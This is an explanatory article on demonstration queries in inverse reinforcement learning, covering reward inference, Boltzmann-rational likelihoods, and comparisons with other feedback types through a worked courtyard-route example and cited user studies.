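# Demonstration queries: learning a reward function by asking people to show the behaviour they want

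## Rewards, trajectories and inferring what someone wants from what they do

A demonstration query is a request for a person to carry out a task from a given starting situation, so that a learning system (the learner) can infer from her behaviour what she wants. She might drive a car in a simulator, steer a robot arm by remote control or walk a route. The learner records what she does and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, with higher scores for behaviour she wants more. The general technique is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well.

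Few tasks come with a reward function. Chess does (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that programs have reached superhuman play by practising against themselves for that score. Nobody has a comparable score for scrambling an egg. An engineer can try to write one, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a system optimising a hand-written reward may exploit it in ways nobody intended. People who can't write a reward function for a task can often still demonstrate the task.

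Control theorists studied this question before it had its current name. Control engineers usually pick a performance index, a formula for how bad each outcome is, and then compute the control law (the rule that turns measurements into steering commands) that minimises it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman started instead from a control law and asked for every performance index that would make it optimal. He gave a complete analysis only for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic indices. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what criterion a human operator is optimising if he performs optimally. Their calculations on published models of human operators were inconclusive, but they noticed that with a free choice of index one can declare any controller optimal, even an unstable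 one.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) credits Stuart Russell with introducing IRL proper in 1998. Russell asked which reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which presents three early methods and describes all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. There are many such rewards, and the field has worked on the problems this causes ever since. Economists studying how people make sequences of choices had independently developed much the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice.

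### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. At each step, the world is in a state s (for example, the cell a robot stands on), and the robot or person takes an action a. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

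Each step gives a reward r(s, a), and the return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. For tasks that run long or never end, most authors discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. For short tasks, γ can be set to 1, which means no discounting.

The reward for a single step is a poor guide to action, because a cheap step now may lead somewhere expensive. The Q-value takes the future into account. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible until the end:

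Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The formula adds the immediate reward to the average value of the best continuation. Q* appears on both sides of the equation, and when γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. A computer can approach it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The Q-value depends on both the reward and the dynamics, so a change in either can change the best action.

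In principle a reward function could hold a separate number for every state and action, far too many to learn from a handful of demonstrations. Much of the work therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, quantities that the learner can measure:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

The learner knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. Without discounting, the return of a trajectory is the same weighted sum, applied to each feature's total over the trajectory. Transport researchers also use weighted sums to describe travellers' preferences. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) write the systematic part of a route's appeal as a weighted sum of attributes such as travel time, cost and number of turns. But if the person cares about something missing from the features, no choice of weights will express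 it.

### A courtyard with four routes

Take a robot that has to cross a courtyard of square cells, some paved and some grass. The person it works for dislikes long detours and may or may not mind wear on the grass. Every step costs 1, and a step onto grass costs a further w. The reward of a whole route is then

R = −length − w × grass

where length counts the steps and grass counts the grass cells crossed. Fixing the cost of a step at 1 gives w a plain meaning. It is the number of extra steps she would accept to spare one cell of grass.

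She knows her own w, but the learner does not. The learner starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of three possible values, 0, 1.5 and 4. There are four routes across.

| Route | Length | Grass cells | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1.5 | Reward if w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | **−4** | −8.5 | −16 |
| B | 6 | 1 | −6 | **−7.5** | −10 |
| C | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | **−8** |
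| D | 10 | 1 | −10 | −11.5 | −14 |
| Best route | | | A | B | C |

Someone indifferent to grass takes A, the short route straight across it. B is the best route when w is 1.5, and C, which stays on the paving, is best when w is 4. D is never best, because it crosses as much grass as B and takes four more steps, so its reward is 4 lower than B's for any w.

The margins between the routes vary with w. At w = 1.5, the rewards of A, B and C are within one point of each other, while at w = 4, route A is 8 points worse than C. The dynamics are simple because the robot goes where she steers it. If the first step commits the robot to a route, the Q-value of that step is the route's reward in the table.

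### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations and doesn't involve learning a reward. It treats the record as a list of states with the action the person took in each, and trains a model to predict the action from the state, much as one trains an image classifier to predict a label. It needs no model of the dynamics or theory of what the person wanted. If the robot will only face the situations in the record, behaviour cloning may well be the better choice.

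But suppose she has shown route B and builders then put a fence across it. The record contains nothing about what to do instead. A learner that has the reward, with w = 1.5, can compare the remaining routes in the table: −8.5 for A, −8 for C and −11.5 for D. The robot therefore takes C, even though nobody demonstrated that route.

Cloning can also fail when the environment has not changed. The training data cover the states that the person visited. A small error takes the robot slightly off her path, into a state where the model has seen fewer examples and so makes more errors, and the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a low error on the recorded actions therefore does not guarantee success once the policy is running. One remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, lets the robot run, asks the expert what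 she would have done in each state it reached, and retrains on her answers. Gammelli and colleagues report that this works well across a wide range of tasks. However, the resulting policy is still specific to the goal and dynamics under which she gave those answers.

Inferring a reward is useful because the reward can still apply when the environment changes. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even slightly more noise in the outcomes of actions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, since there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies, so the learner can use it to plan a new policy. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy might reproduce the expert's right turn at one junction but fail at junctions the expert never reached. A learner that infers the reward could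 find that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful anywhere in the city.

Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes recommended using it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. Economists also infer preferences from behaviour, to predict what people would do under policies with little track record. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, so there is little record of how Danes behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what car owners want from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other rates.

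In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested how well learned rewards carry over to new environments, using small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was scored by its largest shortfall from optimal behaviour across 1,000 environments with unfamiliar dynamics. A policy cloned from one environment fell short by 0.15, and a reward inferred from one environment did slightly worse, at 0.18. The inferred reward did better than the cloned policy only when the demonstrations came from ten diverse environments in turn, which reduced its shortfall to 0.03.

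Some of that gain came from the varied data rather than from the reward, because an imitation method that also used varied dynamics but inferred no reward got down to 0.05. In a second collection, where the environments differed from one another less evenly, taking the environments in turn gave a reward that did barely better than plain cloning (both about 0.20).

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour arises from reward, that a reward learned under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under another, even when the two are nearly the same. The courtyard shows how this can happen. If w could be any number, every value between 1 and 2 would make B the best route. With the fence across B, the best detour is A when w is below 4/3 and C when it is above. Two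 rewards that both make B the best route in the open courtyard can therefore favour different detours in the fenced one. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about traffic, where a reward that reproduces today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a toll or a road closure.

### Bayes' rule

Since several rewards can fit the same behaviour, a learner that settles on one of them throws away information about the others. Many methods instead keep a probability for every candidate. The learner starts with a prior, its probabilities before it has seen any behaviour, and each demonstration turns these into a posterior, its probabilities afterwards. Bayes' rule governs the change. A candidate's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that the observed behaviour would have had if that candidate were the true reward.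 As a formula, for a candidate w and a demonstrated trajectory τ:

P(w | τ) = P(τ | w) P(w) / Σ P(τ | w′) P(w′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates w′ and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

For example, an observer might initially think a cyclist is equally likely to mind hills or not. Cyclists who mind hills take the flat road on 90% of mornings, and other cyclists take it on 50%. If the observer sees her take the flat road one morning, the probability that she minds hills rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. Seeing her take it on a second morning raises the probability to about 0.76. The observer still can't be sure, because cyclists who don't mind hills often take the flat road too.

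In the courtyard the prior is one third for each w. The likelihood is harder to determine, because it depends on how reliably a person acts on what they want.

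## What a demonstration query asks, and how it differs from a comparison

The likelihood also depends on what else she could have done. Suppose the learner shows her routes A and D and asks which is better. If w is 4, she picks D, because D scores −14 and A scores −16. She has only said that D is better than A, not that she wants D. If she had walked D with the whole courtyard open to her, the learner would have to explain why she didn't take B, which is always better.

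### The query and its possible answers

In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) describe any request to a human teacher by two sets. The query space is everything the learner could ask in its current state, and the choice space is everything the person could answer to a given query. In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to a robot that decides which type of question to ask next.

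T(s) is the set of all trajectories that start in state s. In a comparison, the learner chooses two trajectories from T(s) and the person picks one, so there are very many possible queries, each with two possible answers. In a demonstration, there is only one query, "show me what to do from here", and any trajectory in T(s) can be the answer.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also specify which trajectories the learner should count as rejected once it has an answer. Their scheme applies to the courtyard as follows.

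| Request | Possible queries | Possible answers to each | An answer in favour of B | Routes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 1 | 4 | She walks B | A, C, D |
| Comparison | 6 | 2 | The learner shows A and B, and she picks B | A |
| Correction | 4 | 4 | The learner shows A, and she changes it to B | A |
| Yes-or-no rating | 4 | 2 | The learner shows B, and she approves | A, C, D |

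The last row looks too generous. In their own simulations the teacher approved any trajectory above a threshold, and several routes might pass.

In a demonstration query, therefore, the learner sets the situation and the person responds with any trajectory they like. The learner supplies no trajectory. Methods differ in how much of the situation the learner can set. Fitzgerald and colleagues' robot has to ask from whatever state it is in, so it has only one possible query. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner set up the environment before each demonstration. Its experiments varied only the starting state, but the same method could also choose the dynamics.

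*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) describes further variants, using the example of a robot learning to pour water from a bottle. The robot can ask for a demonstration that ends in a given position, perform the first part itself and ask the person to finish, or control some of its joints while the person moves the others. Each variant limits what the person can demonstrate, but they still decide how to do the part the robot leaves open.

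A demonstration query can also name a feature the robot is uncertain about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people demonstrating a task don't attend to everything at once. Someone carrying a coffee cup may keep it upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances, perhaps because she doesn't care about the laptop or perhaps because the cup took all her attention. The robot tells her that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks her to perform the task again with that in mind. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation like this than without guidance. The request is still a demonstration query because the robot doesn't propose a path.

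### Explicit and implicit choice sets

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with the reward the person has in mind. The choice set is explicit when the learner presents the options, as in a comparison, and implicit when the learner has to assume what they were. Nobody lists the options in a demonstration, so the learner assumes that the person chose among all the trajectories she could have performed.

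A reward function scores trajectories, but many answers are not trajectories. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. For comparisons and demonstrations, ψ leaves the answer as it is. For an off switch, suppose the robot sets out along A and she switches it off just before the grass. Pressing the button grounds to the steps so far followed by standing still, and the option she rejected, leaving it alone, grounds to the whole of A. An instruction in words grounds to all the trajectories consistent with it, each with equal probability. "Don't go straight across the grass" fits B, C and D, so at w = 1.5 the reward of that instruction is the average of their rewards, −9.

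If a person always picks the best option, her answer c* from a choice set C tells the learner that

r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every c in C

If she picks B over A in a comparison, w is at least 1. Demonstrating B also implies that B is at least as good as C, so w is between 1 and 2.

The learner got that upper limit without having to draw C or ask about it. This is the attraction of an implicit choice set, which lets the learner leave the search to the person. A robot arm has far too many possible trajectories to show anyone, and even a game with four controls allows more than a million sequences of ten moves.

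However, the learner may be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, as Jeon and colleagues point out. If she didn't know about the paved way round, her choice of B is no evidence about how B compares with C, and the upper limit on w is unfounded. In a comparison, the learner knows the options because it made them, but she can't answer with anything better than those options. Cui and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that asks someone to rank two equally bad ways of gripping an object. She has no way to tell it how to grip the object properly.

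### Requests and records that resemble a demonstration query

Many of the trajectories in inverse reinforcement learning come from records that people made for other purposes, such as the Google Maps trips. Cui and colleagues call learning from an existing collection passive, and call it active when the learner asks for its data. A recorded trip looks just like a demonstration, and the learner interprets it with the same kind of implicit choice set. But the learner didn't choose the situation, so it may have thousands of trips through one junction and none through another. It also didn't set the task, so what looks like a strange route home may have been a trip to buy petrol.

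Jeon and colleagues observe that when a person volunteers feedback and can do so in several ways, the way she chooses also carries information. For example, if she could have corrected the robot's path but switched it off instead, the robot can infer that none of the available corrections seemed good enough to her. The form of the answer to a demonstration query carries no such information, because the learner chose it in advance.

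In most earlier work on choosing queries for IRL, the learner named a state and the expert gave only the action she would take there, not a whole trajectory. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two kinds of query in small grid worlds with simulated experts. A trajectory, which averaged 8.8 steps, was more useful than one action but less useful than the same number of actions requested one at a time. This makes sense because the learner can choose the state for each single action, whereas the expert's own moves determine which states a trajectory visits next.

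The advantage of a whole trajectory over one action mostly disappeared in a grid where a few states held nearly all the information. The courtyard is an extreme case, because if the first step commits the robot to a route, the remaining steps add no information.

Which request is better therefore depends on how hard each is for the person to answer. Bajgar and colleagues use driving as an example that favours trajectories, because driving in a simulator for a while is more natural for a person than labelling many unrelated snapshots. When a person teaches a robot arm by moving it with her hands, she may be unable to demonstrate a single action, as Cakmak and Thomaz noted in 2011. In their pouring task an action is a velocity, and she can't give the arm a velocity without also moving it somewhere.

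DAgger also asks the expert for actions, but along a trajectory the robot produced. Bajgar and colleagues distinguish these requests from demonstrations, in which the expert's own actions determine which states come next.

In a **best-of-K** query, the learner shows K trajectories and the person picks the best. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) studies this request along with pairwise comparisons, full rankings and a slider for how much better one trajectory is than another. With K = 4, the learner could show her every route across the courtyard. Her choice set would then be the same as in a demonstration, and if she answered equally reliably both times, her answer would give exactly the same evidence. It still wouldn't be a demonstration query, because the learner drew the routes and she only had to recognise the one she liked. On a real robot, K trajectories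 are a tiny part of T(s), so the choice sets no longer match.

A correction improves on a trajectory the person is shown, while a demonstration is independent of any particular trajectory. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) makes this distinction, which is usually easy to apply. It is less clear when the robot proposes route A and the person edits it, one stretch after another, until nothing of A is left, because she could have drawn the resulting route C from scratch.

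In Fitzgerald and colleagues' scheme this is a correction, and the learner may conclude only that C beats A. That holds whenever w is above 4/3, so w = 1.5 is still possible. If the learner treats the same route as a demonstration, C must also beat B, which requires w to be at least 2 and rules out 1.5. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways of modelling such feedback, neither of which settles how to interpret it. In one, she chooses between the robot's trajectory and her improved version. In the other, she chooses among all the adjustments she could have made to the robot's position, each of which shifts the rest of its path.

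By the definition above, this was a correction query, because the learner proposed a trajectory. What her answer shows depends on whether starting from A limited her choice. People may stop editing once a route is good enough, or when they get tired. Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulated teacher similarly picks the correction with the highest ratio of reward to distance from the proposed trajectory. If editing took her no effort and she knew that any route was allowed, it is reasonable to treat C as a demonstration, meaning that she prefers it to every other route. Otherwise it is safer to conclude only that she prefers C to A, which is true in both cases because A is one of the other routes.

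### What people ask, and how they take being asked

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes label, demonstration and feature queries. In a label query, the robot performs the skill and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, the robot creates a new scenario and asks the person to perform the skill in it. A feature query asks directly about some aspect of the task, such as whether a particular feature matters. The paper reports one experiment on the questions people ask when they are learning and another on how people respond to a robot's questions.

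In the first experiment, 12 people learned four tabletop tasks, each an abstract version of a familiar activity (stacking coloured circles stood for making a sandwich). They watched videos of two demonstrations per task, had to ask at least three questions, and then performed the task with the objects in a new arrangement. They asked about 41 questions each on average, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries.

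The 4% figure is weak evidence against demonstration queries. Everyone had already seen two demonstrations and could replay them at will, so the experiment measured what people want to know after watching someone do the task.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, by moving its arm. They gave two demonstrations of each skill and then invited questions, which the experimenters had scripted. Simon asked two label queries about pouring cereal, two demonstration queries about salting a salad ("Can you show me how to add salt from here?") and two feature queries about pouring soda. The participants then named the best and worst type of question on three criteria.

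| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for smartest / least smart | 3 / 6 | 2 / 11 | 13 / 1 |
| Votes for most / least informative | 4 / 6 | 8 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Votes for easiest / hardest to answer | 10 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant. People took seven times as long to answer a demonstration query as a label query. The full exchange differed less, at about 31 seconds for a demonstration and 17 for a label, because the robot had to act out the whole skill before it could ask for a label.

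The votes on informativeness are only impressions. No learning algorithm was running, so the experiment can't show which questions would have taught Simon most. And because each type of question always went with the same skill, some of the differences between question types may be due to differences between the cereal, salt and soda skills.

One of the label queries showed a good way of pouring cereal that none of the participants' recorded demonstrations came near. Cakmak and Thomaz think this is because people find it hard to push the arm's joints into that region. A learner whose choice set included every possible trajectory would wrongly treat this way of pouring as one that people had considered and rejected. One of the demonstration queries, by contrast, started with Simon's hand high above the bowl, where people were unlikely to begin on their own, so it produced demonstrations from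 a part of the space that the participants had not covered.

### What the answer demands of the person

To demonstrate a task, she needs the skill to do it, control of the machine and enough time. Bıyık attributes poor demonstrations to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints a robot has and the limits of human cognition. To compare two trajectories, she needs to pay attention to both and tell them apart, which can also be hard when their rewards are close. At w = 1.5, for example, routes B and C differ by half a step's worth of reward.

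Demonstrations and comparisons differ most clearly in physical effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer comparison queries about a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. They compared these people's scores on NASA's standard workload questionnaire with those of 12 others, who had given demonstrations in an earlier study by moving a robot arm by hand. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and without the physical item the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. There is little sign, then, that comparisons took less mental effort, though with groups this small a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

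Demonstrations did better than expected in a larger study, *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021). Half of its 144 online participants landed a simulated spacecraft, and the other half captioned pictures. Each person gave demonstrations, rated proposals with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two proposals, and marked the best part of a proposal. In the landing task, people took longer over comparisons than demonstrations, were more confident in their demonstrations, and ranked demonstrating first of the four methods. In the captioning task, people preferred both thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons to writing their own captions.

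Koppol and colleagues had expected requests with a larger choice space to be harder, and demonstrations have the largest. They suggest that people take shortcuts rather than think through every possible trajectory. If so, the learner's usual assumption about the implicit choice set is convenient but false, even when the person performs well.

The lander had only four controls, and a comparison meant watching two videos, so the result may not carry over to an arm with seven joints. The study also measured people's confidence in their answers, not how much a learner could infer from them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any fixed figure for the burden a demonstration puts on a person. Fitzgerald and colleagues' simulations set this burden at 20 for a demonstration and 10 for a comparison, as an example of how to weigh burden against information. For the lander, the comparison would get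 the higher figure, judging by the time people took.

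## From a demonstrated trajectory to a likelihood

People don't always do what they most prefer. Someone who dislikes walking on grass may still cut a corner when she is late. A learner that rules out every reward function under which her route was second best will eventually rule out the true one. Most methods therefore assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is called the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the best option more reliably. In the courtyard, β = 1 means that each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely.

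Write R(τ; w) for the reward of trajectory τ when the weight is w. If the learner shows her τ₁ and τ₂ and she picks τ₁, the likelihood of her answer is

P(τ₁ | w) = exp(β R(τ₁; w)) / [exp(β R(τ₁; w)) + exp(β R(τ₂; w))]

If she demonstrates τ from the starting state s, the likelihood is

P(τ | w) = exp(β R(τ; w)) / Σ exp(β R(τ′; w)), summing over every τ′ in T(s)

Jeon and colleagues point out that the numerator has the same form in both cases. The denominator, called the normaliser, is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of everything in the choice set. For a demonstration on a real robot, that sum has too many terms to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

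### The courtyard with β = 1

Suppose she walks route C. Its reward is −8 whatever w is, so it is convenient to divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e⁻⁸. Each term in the denominator then depends only on how much better or worse a route is than C. With the routes in the order A, B, C, D:

P(C | w = 0) = 1 / (e⁴ + e² + 1 + e⁻²) = 1 / 63.1 = 0.016

P(C | w = 1.5) = 1 / (e^−0.5 + e^0.5 + 1 + e^−3.5) = 1 / 3.29 = 0.304

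P(C | w = 4) = 1 / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻² + 1 + e⁻⁶) = 1 / 1.14 = 0.879

The three values of w started with equal probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the posterior probability of each value is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, 1.199. This gives about 0.01 for w = 0, 0.25 for w = 1.5 and 0.73 for w = 4.

If she says only that she prefers C to A, the denominators no longer include terms for B and D. The likelihoods become 1 / (e⁴ + 1), 1 / (e^−0.5 + 1) and 1 / (e⁻⁸ + 1). The table gives the results for these answers and for the other three demonstrations.

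| Her answer | Likelihood, w = 0 | Likelihood, w = 1.5 | Likelihood, w = 4 | Posterior, w = 0 | Posterior, w = 1.5 | Posterior, w = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks A | 0.865 | 0.185 | 0.0003 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Walks B | 0.117 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Walks C | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.879 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Walks D | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
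| Prefers C to A | 0.018 | 0.622 | 0.9997 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

Walking C is stronger evidence for w = 4 than preferring C to A, mostly because of route B. At w = 1.5, B is slightly better than C, so a person free to walk B would often do so, and the likelihood of her walking C is only 0.304. The comparison didn't offer her B, so the likelihood of her preferring C to A at the same w is 0.622.

Walking D leads to the same posterior as walking B. D scores 4 less than B for every w, so its likelihood is e⁻⁴ times B's, and that constant factor cancels in Bayes' rule. In effect, the learner treats the four extra steps as error and learns from the one cell of grass.

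### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose that her choices score, on average, an amount ε below the best available. This average doesn't determine how often she takes each route. At w = 1.5, for example, an average shortfall of about 0.37 fits both someone who takes C on three mornings in four and B on the fourth, and someone who takes B on most mornings and D on about one in eleven. Both descriptions also include claims that the assumption doesn't support, such as that she never takes A.

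The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. Entropy measures the spread, and for probabilities p(τ) it is −Σ p(τ) log p(τ). The task is to maximise it under two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the average reward equals the best reward minus ε. With a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint (λ for the total, β for the average reward), setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

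−log p(τ) − 1 + λ + β R(τ) = 0

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) × exp(λ − 1)

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every trajectory and must make the probabilities add up to 1, so it equals one over the normaliser. The remaining multiplier, β, takes whatever value produces the shortfall ε. A shortfall near zero requires a very large β. β is 0 if the demonstrator does only as well as random choice, and negative if the demonstrator does worse.

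The derivation assumes a fixed shortfall in a single choice, but learners usually fix β and apply it to every candidate reward, which lets the shortfall vary. In the courtyard with β = 1, the average shortfall is 0.31 at w = 0, 0.37 at w = 1.5 and 0.25 at w = 4. It stays small because only four routes compete. A robot arm has vastly more mediocre trajectories, and each takes some probability away from the good ones, so a β that describes a careful person in the courtyard could describe a very careless one demonstrating on the arm.

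The argument shows which distribution a modeller should use if all she knows about people is their average shortfall, but it doesn't show that people choose this way.

Rawat and Rust describe how economists reach the same formula from a different starting point. Economists assume that the person always takes the option she likes best at that moment, but that her preference depends partly on things the observer can't see, such as wet grass one morning or someone she wants to avoid on the paved side another. The value of each option is its reward plus a random shock that only she observes. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side), the probability that she chooses a given option is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to one over the scale of the shocks. The Gumbel distribution is used for convenience, since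 normally distributed shocks would be at least as natural but don't give a closed-form formula.

On this account, β measures how much of her reasoning the learner can't see, not how rational she is. The arithmetic is the same, but the two accounts differ in what a departure from the predicted best route means. Jeon and colleagues' satisficer would have been better off on that route, while the economists' chooser made the right decision given something the learner didn't know.

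### Very reliable demonstrators

Dividing the top and bottom of the demonstration likelihood by its numerator gives

P(τ | w) = 1 / Σ exp(β [R(τ′; w) − R(τ; w)])

As β grows without limit, the likelihood falls to zero if any trajectory τ′ scores higher than the demonstrated one, because the term for τ′ in the sum also grows without limit. If none does, the terms for all lower-scoring trajectories vanish, and the likelihood approaches 1, or 1/k if k trajectories tie for best. In the limit, a candidate reward passes only if the demonstrated trajectory scores at least as well as every other, which is the test for a person who always picks the best option.

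If she walks C, w = 1.5 fails, even though C is only half a step worse than B at that value. With β = 1, w = 1.5 keeps a probability of 0.25, and with β = 10 it keeps less than 0.01.

A learner can use constraints without calculating any probabilities, but constraints have two drawbacks. First, a reward of zero for everything satisfies every constraint, since all trajectories then tie. The limiting likelihood is more discriminating here. In the courtyard, it is 1/4 for the all-zero reward and 1 for a reward that makes C the only best route. Second, some demonstrations rule out every candidate. No w makes D the best route, so a learner that relies on constraints can conclude nothing from seeing her walk it. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) make a similar criticism of earlier methods that looked for a reward under which the demonstrations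 beat all alternatives by a clear margin. There may be no such reward when the demonstrations are imperfect, as real drivers' routes often are.

### What happens without the normaliser

The normaliser depends on w, so it cannot be dropped as a constant factor when applying Bayes' rule, even though it is the hard part to compute. In the courtyard, it is 55 times larger at w = 0 than at w = 4.

Without it, the learner weighs each candidate only by exp(R(τ; w)). For route C that is e⁻⁸ at all three values, so the posterior equals the prior, and the learner gains nothing from seeing a person walk twice the shortest distance to stay off the grass. For route B the three weights are e⁻⁶, e^−7.5 and e⁻¹⁰, which give a posterior of 0.81 for w = 0, 0.18 for w = 1.5 and 0.01 for w = 4. The learner concludes that she doesn't mind grass, even though she walked two extra steps to avoid two cells of it.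 This happens because any route that touches grass gets a higher reward when the penalty for grass is smaller, and the calculation ignores that route A would have gained even more.

Without the normaliser, the result also depends on how the designer defines the features. Suppose he counts the grass cells she spares, out of a possible three, and makes w the bonus for each. This raises every route's reward by 3w, so no one would choose differently and the correct posterior doesn't change. But the unnormalised weights for route B become e⁻⁶, e⁻³ and e², and the learner assigns 99% probability to w being 4.

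Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) take this shortcut in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They write the probability of a demonstration as proportional to its exponentiated reward, which is correct for a fixed set of weights. They then multiply the same expression by the prior to get a belief about the weights, where the missing factor matters. They limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1, which stops the belief from favouring ever larger weights but doesn't account for the alternatives to the demonstration. If the prior is uniform, the most probable weights are those that point in the direction of the demonstrated features, whatever else she could have done.

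It is harder to judge how much harm this does. In their method, the demonstrations only supply a starting belief, which the person's answers to comparison queries then refine, so later answers can correct a bad start. The approach also does not require the shortcut. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, gives the same update with a general term for the probability of a demonstration and lets the designer choose the model for that term. A designer who chooses a normalised model avoids the problem.

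### One choice of route, or a choice at every step

So far she has chosen a whole trajectory at once. This is the trajectory-level model of Ziebart and colleagues, who developed it to learn the preferences of taxi drivers. The other common model has her choose afresh at every step. It comes from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), and it applies the Boltzmann formula to actions, with the optimal Q-value in place of the reward:

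P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; w)), summing over the actions a′ available in s

The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise her total reward, so she isn't exploring, and that she follows the same policy throughout.

In the courtyard the two models agree, because the Q-value of the first step is just the route's reward. They can disagree sharply elsewhere. Imagine a junction where the left turn leads to a single path worth 1 and the right turn leads to a second junction with nine paths, each worth 0.9. With β = 1, the trajectory-level model has ten paths competing on equal terms:

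P(left) = e¹ / (e¹ + 9e^0.9) = 2.72 / 24.85 = 0.11

The action-level model looks only at the best that can follow each turn, which is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right:

P(left) = e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.9) = 0.52

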